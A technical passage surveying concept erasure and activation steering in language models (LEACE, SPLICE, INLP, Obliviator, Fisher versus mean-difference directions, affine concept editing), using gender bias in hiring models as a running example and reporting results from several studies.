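Among the linear edits that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE is again the one that changes the activations least. The conditions conflict if the concept and the label covary with the activations along the same direction, because no edit can both delete and preserve a direction.

Suppose the label is a manager's rating that rewards experience but also favours men, *y = e + g/2*. Before the edit, the first number in the activation has a covariance of 1.5 with the rating, and the second a covariance of 1. SPLICE turns the activation into (1.5*e*, *e*), which contains no gender but has the same covariances, because the extra weight on experience replaces the part of the association that came from gender.

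An older method, mean projection, removes the component along *c* at right angles, without whitening. The edits compare as follows.

| Edit | Edited activation | Fixed score equal to the first number |
|---|---|---|
| None | (*g + e*, *e*) | *g + e* |
| Mean projection | (0, *e*) | 0 |
| LEACE | (*e*, *e*) | *e* |
| SPLICE | (1.5*e*, *e*) | 1.5*e* |

All three edits send the same direction, (1, 0), to zero, so they have the same kernel (the set of directions a projection sends to zero). Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same kernel, linear classifiers refitted on their edited activations make the same predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum and there is no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). An invertible linear map converts one projection's output into the other's, and under these conditions the refitted weights compensate for that map. In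 the table, each edit retains only *e*, so a new classifier can recover *e* equally well from any of them.

The choice between these methods therefore hardly matters to a company that trains a small new classifier on erased activations. It matters more if training penalizes large weights, because the classifier can read *e* from (1.5*e*, *e*) with smaller weights than from (0, *e*). The methods also differ when the classifier is frozen, as the last column shows. A language model is usually frozen in the same way, since nobody refits its later weights after each edit. Those weights combine the numbers in a fixed way, so it matters where the edit puts the surviving information.

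Holstege and colleagues tested frozen Llama models on openings such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for *plumber*, low for *nurse*) and a factual score (high for *waiter*, low for *waitress*). They estimated how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds that the model continued with "he" rather than "she", where a factor of 1 means no influence.

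| Model and edit | Stereotype factor | Factual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both edits remove most of the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE keeps more of the factual knowledge. They also overshoot. Where the stereotype factor falls below 1, a stereotypically male job now makes "she" slightly more likely. In Llama 2, SPLICE raises the factual factor well above its original value even though it preserves the covariance, perhaps because of the kind of exaggeration that turned *e* into 1.5*e*.

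The result only resembles the separation the employer wants, which would keep the knowledge and remove its misuse. Stereotype and fact are two concepts here, each with its own labels. But the gender a hiring model needs for a pronoun is the same concept as the gender that might sway its decision, and no set of labels distinguishes them. SPLICE also worked at the last layer in these tests, but Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

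### What linearly guarded activations can still reveal

Even when an eraser leaves no linear probe able to read gender from a model's activations, a linear classifier working from the same activations can still reveal gender through its decisions. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that erasure prevents this for some yes-or-no decisions but not in general. A log-linear model computes a linear score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities, as a language model does for the next word.

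Their main counterexample has four equally large clusters of activations. Group A occupies (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B occupies (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the sign of the product of the two coordinates gives a person's group. Both groups average (0, 0), so the activations have zero covariance with the group and LEACE would leave them unchanged. A linear probe trained in the usual way ends up making the same guess for everyone.

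Now let a classifier sort these people into four jobs, with one score per job:

*α(h₁ + h₂), α(−h₁ + h₂), α(−h₁ − h₂), α(h₁ − h₂)*

Each score is linear. For someone at (1, 1) the scores are 2*α*, 0, −2*α* and 0, and with *α* = 3 the first job gets a probability of 99.5%. Everyone goes to the job that matches their corner, so the first and third jobs contain only group A, and the second and fourth only group B. The choice of the highest score reveals the group even though no single score does, because choosing a maximum is not a linear operation.

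Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any case where linear boundaries cut the space into regions that each contain only one group. Some log-linear model with enough classes then reveals the group almost completely, however well the activations are guarded. The last step of a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, so it may have enough classes to do this, although earlier work had assumed it was safe because it was linear.

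Their positive result covers decisions with two outcomes. If no rule of the form "guess A if *w·h + b* is positive" guesses the group better than a constant guess does, then a linear yes-or-no decision doesn't help anyone guess the group either. An observer who sees only the decision can guess A after a yes, guess A after a no, or ignore it. The first two strategies are themselves linear rules on the activations, so by assumption they do no better than a constant guess. The formal version considers only classifiers that output one of two fixed probabilities, so only how often a guess is right matters, not how confident it is.

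This assumption is stronger than zero covariance, as the four clusters show. The rule "guess A if *h₁ + h₂* is greater than 1" is right for three of the four clusters. Ordinary probe training doesn't arrive at this rule because its loss heavily penalises the mistakes on the fourth cluster, but a frozen model could have learned the same boundary for its own task. If the model selects only the people at (1, 1) for interview, it selects half of group A and nobody from group B. LEACE therefore equalises the average *scores* of two groups without necessarily equalising their interview rates.

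Unequal group sizes create another gap. Suppose 90% of applicants are men, and a model interviews half of the men and a tenth of the women. An observer guessing an applicant's gender still does best by guessing "man" every time, whatever the model decided. By the theorem's measure, the decision therefore reveals nothing about gender, even though the model interviews men at five times the rate of women.

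Erasure in a middle layer guarantees even less, because more nonlinear layers follow. The product in the four-cluster example equals (|*h₁ + h₂*| − |*h₁ − h₂*|)/2 at every cluster. An MLP can compute this with four ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. So a linear probe could read the group perfectly one layer after a successful linear erasure.

### Guarding against stronger probes

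One way to erase more of a concept is to guard against a larger class of probes. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compares existing methods by the class each one guards against. INLP and LEACE guard against linear functions of the activation, a successor called QLEACE guards against quadratic ones, and kernel methods guard against functions from a family the researcher chooses.

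A quadratic eraser would remove the group information from the four clusters, since *h₁h₂* is quadratic. It would not be enough for eight clusters at (±1, ±1, ±1), with the group given by the sign of the product of all three numbers. Both groups then have the same means and covariances, so quadratic probes fail, but the cubic function *h₁h₂h₃* identifies the group perfectly. With more coordinates, the same construction defeats probes of any fixed degree. Only statistical independence, where the edited activations have the same distribution in both groups, rules out every probe.

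Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim directly for independence, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is computed by finding the smooth function of the activation and the function of the attribute that covary most strongly, then finding further such pairs, and adding up the squared covariances. With a suitable family of functions, the total is zero only if the activation and the attribute are independent.

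Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, works in rounds. A small network transforms the activations to lower their HSIC with the attribute while keeping their HSIC high with the original activations and, if available, the task labels. A second step picks out functions of the result that preserve this useful information and have no covariance with the attribute. The output becomes the input to the next round. When they tried to do everything in a single round, the attribute remained partly readable.

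The experiments measured success on three standard datasets. Bias in Bios contains short biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Since 53.7% of the subjects are men, a probe with no information about gender can score 53.7% by always predicting male. The other two datasets consist of tweets, and the task is to predict the writer's mood in one and whether the tweet mentions another user in the other. Their "race" labels distinguish African-American English from Standard American English, so they describe dialect rather than self-reported race.

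On all three datasets, the attribute could still be predicted with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods were applied. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance. On the mentions dataset, the gap between the two dialect groups in how often a classifier predicted a mention fell from 21.9 percentage points to 0.6.

These figures depend on the probes being good enough. Akbari and colleagues describe one edit after which neural-network probes scored no better than chance, which would normally count as complete erasure. But a support vector machine could still read gender with about 80% accuracy, and neural networks reached about the same accuracy after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions. The information was still there, but the first probes had failed to learn it.

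### What nonlinear erasure costs

Biographies often reveal a person's gender while describing their career, so it is hard to erase gender information without losing some career information too. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to limit this loss with a different design. An encoder compresses each activation into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from the code and the person's gender label. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't have to contain it. A penalty on the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between code and gender reduces any gender information that remains in the code.

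Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on Bias in Bios, at settings where probes could predict gender about equally well after either method. The range for Obliviator covers versions with and without access to the profession labels. Their own method doesn't use those labels.

| Source of activations | Profession accuracy before erasure | Gender accuracy after | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
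|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5% | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 84.8% | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 83.4% | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The Llama row shows the smallest loss of accuracy, partly because the least gender information was erased there. Gender can still be predicted at nine points above chance. For BERT and DeepSeek, nearly complete erasure lowers accuracy by 6 to 9 points with the newer method and by far more with Obliviator. Akbari and colleagues, who developed Obliviator, however, reported only a mild loss on DeepSeek activations when it could use the profession labels. They concluded that the loss comes from how a particular model mixes gender and profession information, not from an unavoidable link between the two. The large improvement within a few months partly supports this conclusion, since much of the earlier loss came from the erasure method.

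How much erasure harms other predictions also depends on the data used to fit the eraser. In a test with tweets, Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly mood correlated with dialect. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing the race probe's accuracy to 55% lowered the accuracy of mood predictions only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same degree of erasure lowered it from 72.4% to 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of how activations depend on race.

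Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the label is correlated with the group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of one and 20% of the other are labeled yes. Decisions that are independent of group must approve the same share of each. Whatever that share is, the error rates in the two groups add up to at least 60 percentage points, so at least 30% of all decisions will disagree with the label. In hiring, this disagreement may not be a loss if the labels record an earlier employer's biased choices.

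Even the newer method doesn't quite make its codes independent of the erased concept. Simai and colleagues tested the codes for the two tweet datasets statistically. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence on race. With samples of 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. Their main type of probe, a neural network, had missed some of this dependence. On the dataset about mentions, where chance is 50.1%, it reached 52.9% accuracy, while a simple nearest-neighbour method reached 57.3%.

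In Simai and colleagues' theory, erasure is complete if the decoder reconstructs every activation perfectly and the code is independent of the attribute. The code then contains everything about the activation except the attribute. But training isn't guaranteed to reach those conditions, and the theory assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute to begin with. In a simulation, they relaxed that assumption by making one useful quantity increasingly dependent on the attribute. The attribute stayed unreadable throughout, but the code gradually lost that quantity while keeping the others.

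### How much can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on what any eraser can retain if it removes a concept completely:

*I(h′; h) ≤ H(h | z)*

The left side is the information, in bits, that the edited activation keeps about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that none occurs in both groups, so an activation always determines the group. The second assumption nearly holds for Bias in Bios, where probes on unedited activations identify gender more than 99% of the time.

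Suppose there are four equally likely activations. Men have *x₁* or *x₂*, and women have *x₃* or *x₄*. The activation carries two bits of information, one of which is gender. An eraser that maps *x₁* and *x₃* to *a*, and *x₂* and *x₄* to *b*, removes gender and keeps the other bit, which is the most the bound allows.

This works because the two groups have matching distributions. Suppose instead that 90% of women have *x₃* and 10% have *x₄*, while men still split evenly. If the eraser keeps the men's two activations apart, it must also divide the women evenly between *a* and *b*, or the result would reveal gender. It therefore has to send some women with *x₃* to *a* and others to *b* at random, even though their activations are identical. This retains about 0.55 bits, below the bound of 0.73. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* finds the same pattern in experiments with artificial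 data, where its erasers reach the bound when the distributions match but not otherwise. In hiring, this randomness could lead to different decisions for two women with identical CVs.

The bound also treats all information alike. One bit is a small part of what a CV contains, but it may overlap with the information that predicts who can do the job. In Simai and colleagues' data on toxic language, the topic of a text alone predicted whether it was toxic with 71.4% accuracy. An eraser that pushes probes below that level has to delete some information about the topic.

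### What erasure does to knowledge and use

If the activations at some layer are independent of gender, everything the model computes from them is too. The interview rate will then be the same for men and women, and so will the rate at which the model writes "she" in a summary, because later layers can no longer distinguish Maria from Martin by gender. Complete erasure prevents later layers from using gender only by removing their knowledge of it. It also blocks any routes from gender to the decision that a norm permits.

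Even this result requires editing more than one token's vector. Later layers attend to every position in the text, and Simai and colleagues note that attention to unedited positions partly undoes an edit at an earlier layer. Editing each position separately isn't enough either. If *h₁* from the four-cluster example sits at one token and *h₂* at another, each alone is independent of the group, but together they reveal it. The eraser has to make all positions jointly independent of gender, which is much harder to achieve and check than what the experiments above measured, where each text was a single vector.

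A frozen model must also be able to work with the edited activations. Simai and colleagues replaced final-layer activations in Qwen2.5-7B with a decoder's reconstructions while the model was generating text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807, and the output was unusable. Reconstructing the activations without changing the concept did the same damage. When the code that the decoder reconstructs from was four times as large, perplexity was 10.9. Their most fluent version keeps the original activation and adds a correction to it, so it is a form of steering, not erasure.

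Even a perfect eraser can leave a model's decisions dependent on the erased concept, because an earlier layer may have already used it. Suppose half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants belong to a rowing club. An early layer combines gender and rowing into one number, which is +1 for men who row and women who don't, and −1 for everyone else. Half of each group has +1, so the number is independent of gender, and an eraser may leave it in place. If the model selects everyone with +1 for an interview, it selects men and women at the same rate. But changing any applicant's gender, with everything else fixed, would reverse the decision about that person, even though no later layer can read gender.

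Simai and colleagues' theory excludes this case with an extra assumption, which fails when two values of a trait are exactly equally common. Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause almost the same problem. If 52% of each group row, the combined number identifies gender with 52% accuracy. Most tests would count that as chance, but a change of gender would still reverse every decision. A probe score near 50% after erasure is therefore good evidence that the two groups get similar decisions overall, but much weaker evidence that Maria would get the same decision as Martin.

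Partial erasure can leave a model both knowing a concept and acting on it. After LEACE is applied at a middle layer, a nonlinear probe may still read gender and the next MLP may still act on it. The same is true of affine concept editing, which sets a single component to the same value for everyone. An incomplete edit might also happen to remove the information the decision relied on and keep what the model needs to choose a pronoun, which is what the employer wants. The covariance condition doesn't show which outcome occurred, because it involves only the activations and the concept, not the weights that read the activations.

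## Why the direction that reveals a concept is not the one that moves behaviour

To find out whether a model uses a concept, a researcher has to look at the model's output. A simple test is to erase the concept, let the model finish its computation, and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this method in one of the first systematic tests of whether a language model uses the information that probes find in it.

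### Deleting a concept and watching the output

Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from context. The concepts they tested were grammatical, such as a word's part of speech or whether it begins a phrase. They ran INLP on BERT's final activations until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common label. They passed the edited activations to the step that predicts the word. Any edit might do some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any edit, BERT got about 94% of the words right, because the input included the word in this version of the test.

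| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT apparently relied on it. Probes could also easily detect the start of a phrase, but removing that information did no damage. The last row is weak evidence, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the damage from removal.

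The result for phrases holds only for the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and removed phrase boundaries at a middle layer, predictions got somewhat worse. BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers and still carry them in the final layer without using them there, as a hiring model could do with gender.

The test also assumes that INLP deletes the concept and little else. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back after the edit and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so that edit had removed other information too. They warned that a probe may rely on any feature that correlates with the label.

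*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe can use a correlated feature even when it does not need it. Suppose an activation has one number for gender and one for profession, and the gender number alone separates men from women perfectly. The people closest to the boundary are a man at (1, 0.5) and a woman at (−1, −0.5). A man and a woman with the opposite professions are further away, at (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5). Standard training tends to maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A probe that reads only gender has a margin of 1, while a probe with weights (1, 0.5) has a margin of 1.12. Training therefore tends to produce the second probe, although it is no more accurate.

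INLP would then project out the direction (1, 0.5). Consider a classifier that reads only the profession number and so ignores gender. After the edit, the number it reads is

*0.8 × profession − 0.4 × gender*

The edit has made a classifier depend on gender that did not depend on it before.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained models. They built classifiers that did not use a given concept by training them only on examples where the concept had a single value, so deleting the concept should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier guessed at random after the edit. Amnesic probing would therefore have wrongly indicated that it used the concept. Stopping INLP early didn't help. In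 an artificial task where concept and label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier already depended more on the concept than before the edit when its accuracy first dropped.

INLP can delete more than the intended concept, so damage after a deletion is weak evidence that the model used that concept. This problem matters less when a deletion causes no damage, as with the start of a phrase. That result still applies only to the layer tested and to information that a linear probe can read.

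### Two directions for one concept

In Kumar and colleagues' argument, the probe goes astray because of a few examples near the boundary. But the mismatch that made INLP wasteful, between a probe's direction and the direction in which the groups differ, usually remains even with unlimited data. Let *δ* be the difference between the two groups' average activations, and let *Σ* be the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. A probe with weights *w* separates the groups' average scores by *w·δ*. Within each group, the scores have variance *wᵀΣw*. A good probe makes the first quantity large compared with the second, so it maximises

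*(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)*

Setting the derivative to zero shows that *Σw* must be proportional to *δ*, which gives

*w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ*

This is the Fisher discriminant. If both groups have normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. The discriminant points along the mean difference *δ* only in special cases, for example when the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

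Suppose the mean difference between men and women is (1, 0), both numbers have variance 1 within each group, and their covariance is 0.8. Then *Σ⁻¹δ* is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees away from the mean difference. The second number has the same average for men and women, but the probe gives it weight because it tends to rise and fall with the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first cancels much of the variation unrelated to gender. The gap between the average scores stays at 1, while the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6. With equally large, normally distributed groups, the share of correct guesses rises from 69% to 80%.

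The better probe gives a worse direction to erase. Projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves a mean difference of about (0.39, 0.49), which is about 62% as long as the original, and a new probe can still guess gender correctly 59% of the time. Projecting out (1, 0) would have removed the mean difference entirely.

Steering can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that changing an applicant's gender changes the activation by exactly the mean difference, (1, 0). The table shows three scores that later layers might compute, and how much each changes when we move the activation along either direction.

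| Score computed by later layers | Change along (1, 0) | Change along (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 1 |
| Second number | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 × first number + second number | 0.8 | 0 |

In the second row, gender has no effect on the score, but an auditor who steered along the probe's direction would find an apparent bias against men. In the third row, changing gender shifts every score by 0.8, but the same auditor would find no bias. Projecting out the probe's direction would also leave that score unchanged.

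The mean difference is a better candidate for steering than the probe's direction, but it does not necessarily capture gender alone. As with LEACE, it may also include a difference in experience, and steering along it would then test the effect of both together.

### How far apart the directions are in real models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

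*w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* gives a direction close to the Fisher discriminant, and a very large one gives the mean difference. Their data had fewer examples than dimensions, so *Σ* had no inverse and a small *λ* gave a direction only similar to Fisher's. In the example above, *λ* = 1 gives (1, −0.4), about 22 degrees from the mean difference.

The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the measure was how much steering raised the likelihood of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was how much steering raised the odds of a positive word after the opening of a review. Stronger steering has larger effects overall, so a direction could score higher just by disrupting the model more. The experiments therefore compared directions at strengths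 that changed the model's next-word predictions equally on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe and the best steering direction were different. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe, but the best steering direction was much closer to it. For truthfulness, pushing along the best probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of pushing along the mean difference. Directions at the probe end were roughly 63 to 76 degrees from the mean difference, compared with 39 degrees in the example.

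Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For each combination, they found the range of directions that worked about as well as the best one for probing, and the same range for steering. In 59 of the 60, the steering range lay further towards the mean difference than the probing range did. The two ranges overlapped in four of those 59 and were separate in the other 55. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model either.

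It is less clear which direction steers best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference, but the probe used whole reviews while the steering prompts contained only their openings. When both used the same texts, the advantage vanished in two models and shrank in the third. The gap between reading and steering remained in this check, but the results no longer supported any particular compromise between the two.

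The layer where a concept is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where pushing on it most changes the output. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that probes on a Qwen model that handles text, sound and images read emotion in text best at the last of its 28 layers. Pushing towards joy at that layer raised the estimated probability that the output was joyful by only 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Pushing at four earlier layers together raised it by 0.55. They describe this as a 26-fold gap, but part of it comes from comparing four layers with one. Pushing at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, though the uncertainty interval for that result just included zero.

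### Readable concepts that do not control the output

A poor choice of direction can't explain every failure to steer. Walsh and Barkett's study of gains and losses used the mean difference as its direction, computed from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was settled or unrealized. At layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, position along this direction ordered the two prompts correctly in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of pairs that asked the model to choose a wager.

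Pushing either way along the direction slightly raised the average wager, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. It rose by 7 to 15 francs at the four positive strengths and by 12 francs at the negative one. If the direction controlled risk-taking, pushing one way should raise wagers and pushing the other way should lower them. Pairs that lay further apart along the direction also did not show larger differences in wagers.

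Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled. Pushing towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to only 20%, and overall accuracy stayed near chance. Because the push hardly changed the model's answers about the concept, its failure to change the wagers is weak evidence about whether they depend on the concept. Walsh and Barkett also intervened at only one layer and only on the last token of the text.

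Two medical studies looked at a different kind of knowledge, internal signals that could help a model correct its mistakes. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, examined exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least 60% of its attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% it would get by always choosing the more common type.

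Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model with fixed directions on 1,273 questions, and none of them reliably improved its accuracy. In three runs that Liu examined closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the model's answers, but the new answers were no better overall and often worse. Steering along a direction common to several kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Projecting out the mean difference for the long-reasoning errors lowered it by 3.6 points, while projecting out random directions made almost no difference on average.

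Timing may explain part of this. The probe used activations from the end of the finished response. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, accuracy on the same task was only 54.4%, against 50% for chance. Much of the signal may not exist yet when the model starts to go wrong. Liu also found that the direction for these errors overlapped heavily with the general difference between right and wrong answers, so an edit could easily disturb correct reasoning. A small neural network trained to edit the activations did somewhat better than any fixed direction, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104. The information may be of some use for correction even though no single direction was.

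The gap looks much larger in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 short medical cases and flagged 65 of the 144 dangerous ones, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations scored 0.982 at ranking dangerous cases above harmless ones. Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed cases with four kinds of intervention, three in Qwen and one in a model built around labelled medical concepts.

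The best result came from pushing Qwen's activations along the mean difference between the dangerous cases it had caught and those it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made Qwen miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and made Qwen miss 5, about the same as a random direction. Another method found 3,695 features associated with danger, but fixing the top 20 at high values changed none of the model's verdicts on the dangerous cases. In the model built around medical concepts, changing the relevant concepts spoiled more verdicts than it corrected and did no better than changing random ones.

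The gap of 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues report is probably too large. It subtracts a detection rate from a ranking score, and these measure different things. Their program for classifying the model's answers also missed some warnings, and a better version raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have used the source of each case as a shortcut, since a physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source would score about 0.83. Kumar and colleagues' warning about correlated features therefore applies here, although the probe's actual score of 0.982 suggests that it detected more than the source.

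### Confidence and the decision to decline

The study of confidence by Kumaran and colleagues is the clearest case here of an internal signal that does move behaviour. Before steering anything, they asked models the same 1,000 quiz questions twice, first without and then with the option to decline. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined in the second. When its confidence was 0.1 higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. This effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other predictor they tried.

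The steering experiment with Gemma 3 27B used 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. The steering direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. Because all 50 answers were right, the direction could not just separate correct answers from wrong ones. Steering along it greatly changed how often the model declined to answer when given 500 other questions.

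The choice of those 50 questions weakens the result somewhat. "High confidence" meant a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the direction already contained some of the tendency to decline. Its effect on how often the model declined is therefore unsurprising. The first-round measurements avoid this problem, but they only show a correlation.

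Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on unanswerable questions has a similar limitation, because the direction they used also captured the behaviour it was meant to influence. They pushed models along the mean difference between questions for which none of six attempts gave a correct answer and questions for which at least one did. The models had already declined to answer most of the first group. The push made models decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often where they had been giving varying wrong answers, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept repeating the same wrong answer.

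The same problem would arise in hiring. A direction computed from the difference between accepted and rejected applicants would probably change interview decisions when added to the activations. But it would include experience, education and anything else that affects those decisions, so the change would not show that the model uses gender. A direction computed from the difference between men's and women's CVs tests for gender more directly, but is more likely to have no effect.

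### What a failed attempt at steering can show

If steering along a gender direction leaves a hiring model's decisions unchanged, the model may still use gender. The direction may be the best one for detecting gender with a probe but not the one that affects the decisions. The steering may also be applied after the model has computed its decision, or to only one of several tokens that carry the gender information.

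Even a push in exactly the right direction can leave the average score unchanged, because opposite effects can cancel. If a model favours men for warehouse jobs and women for care jobs, a push towards "male" raises scores for warehouse jobs and lowers them for care jobs. An auditor has to look at the changes for individual applicants and for each kind of job.

A failed attempt to steer a model's behaviour is more informative if the experiment also measures a second output that the push should change. Liu checked that the steering code could change how often a model refused requests, which showed that the code worked but not that the direction for reasoning errors was the right one. For a hiring model, the pronoun in its summary of the applicant is a closer check on the direction. If the push changes neither the pronoun nor the interview decision, it may have been ineffective. If it reliably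 turns "she" into "he" while individual interview decisions stay the same, the model uses that direction to represent gender, and the interview decision probably doesn't depend on it at that layer. The applicant's name could still affect the decision through an earlier layer or a different representation.

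## Editing activations while the model decides

Suppose an employer has found a direction in the activations that does affect interview decisions. The three common ways to edit the activations along it have similar formulas but different effects on the gap between two groups.

### Three edits on one number line

Let *u* be a gender direction of length 1. The component of an activation *h* along *u* is the number *h·u*, so every applicant has a position on a number line. Suppose Martin Keller is at 7, which is also the average for men, and Maria is at 3, which is also the average for women.

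Adding a vector moves everyone by the same amount:

*h′ = h + αu*

With *α* = −4, Martin moves to 3, where Maria was. But Maria moves to −1, so they are still 4 apart.

Removing the component along the direction, as each round of INLP does, moves everyone to zero:

*h′ = h − (h·u)u*

This closes the gap, but zero is even further from the men's average than the women's average is, so it isn't a neutral value. The later layers may never have received such activations in training.

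Affine concept editing moves everyone to a chosen value *b*, usually the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

*h′ = h − (h·u − b)u*

Here *b* is 5, so Martin moves down by 2 and Maria moves up by 2. The program doesn't need group labels, because the size and direction of each move depend on where the applicant started.

Now suppose a later layer adds half of this component to the interview score.

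| Edit | Martin's position | Maria's position | Added to Martin's score | Added to Maria's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Add −4*u* | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Remove the component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine concept editing | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Adding the vector lowers both scores by 2 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The gap in interview rates may still change, but only because one group has more people near the cutoff. Affine editing gives each applicant the average of the two original amounts. None of the three edits changes gender information along other directions.

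### Company details that defeat instructions

Karvonen and Marks compared affine concept editing with simply telling a model not to discriminate. They took 111 real CVs from the information technology sector and made versions of each with names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. The models then decided whether to interview each candidate. Four were open models (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B), and the main commercial ones were GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

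Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned emphatically against discriminating for or against disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest explained the principle of equal opportunity in several paragraphs.

In a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over all four, the gap between Black and white candidates' interview rates was at most 2 points in every model. However, GPT-4o still favoured women by 3.8 points.

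The racial gap grew when the prompt also included text about company culture from Meta's careers page. It reached 6.6 to 8.9 points in the three commercial models and nearly 12 in Mistral, even though the instructions were the same. Substantial gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks still found gaps of similar size after deleting the passages in Meta's text that praise diversity and might have explained the direction of the gaps. The direction was also the same for a job in Texas at Palantir, a data analysis company, and it matches the preferences in Wang, Shen and Thaler's hiring study.

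Gemini's racial gap fell from 8.4 points to almost nothing when the model had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. It returned to 7.2 points when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Because such small changes to the task had such large effects, a model's behavior on one prompt is weak evidence of its behavior on another.

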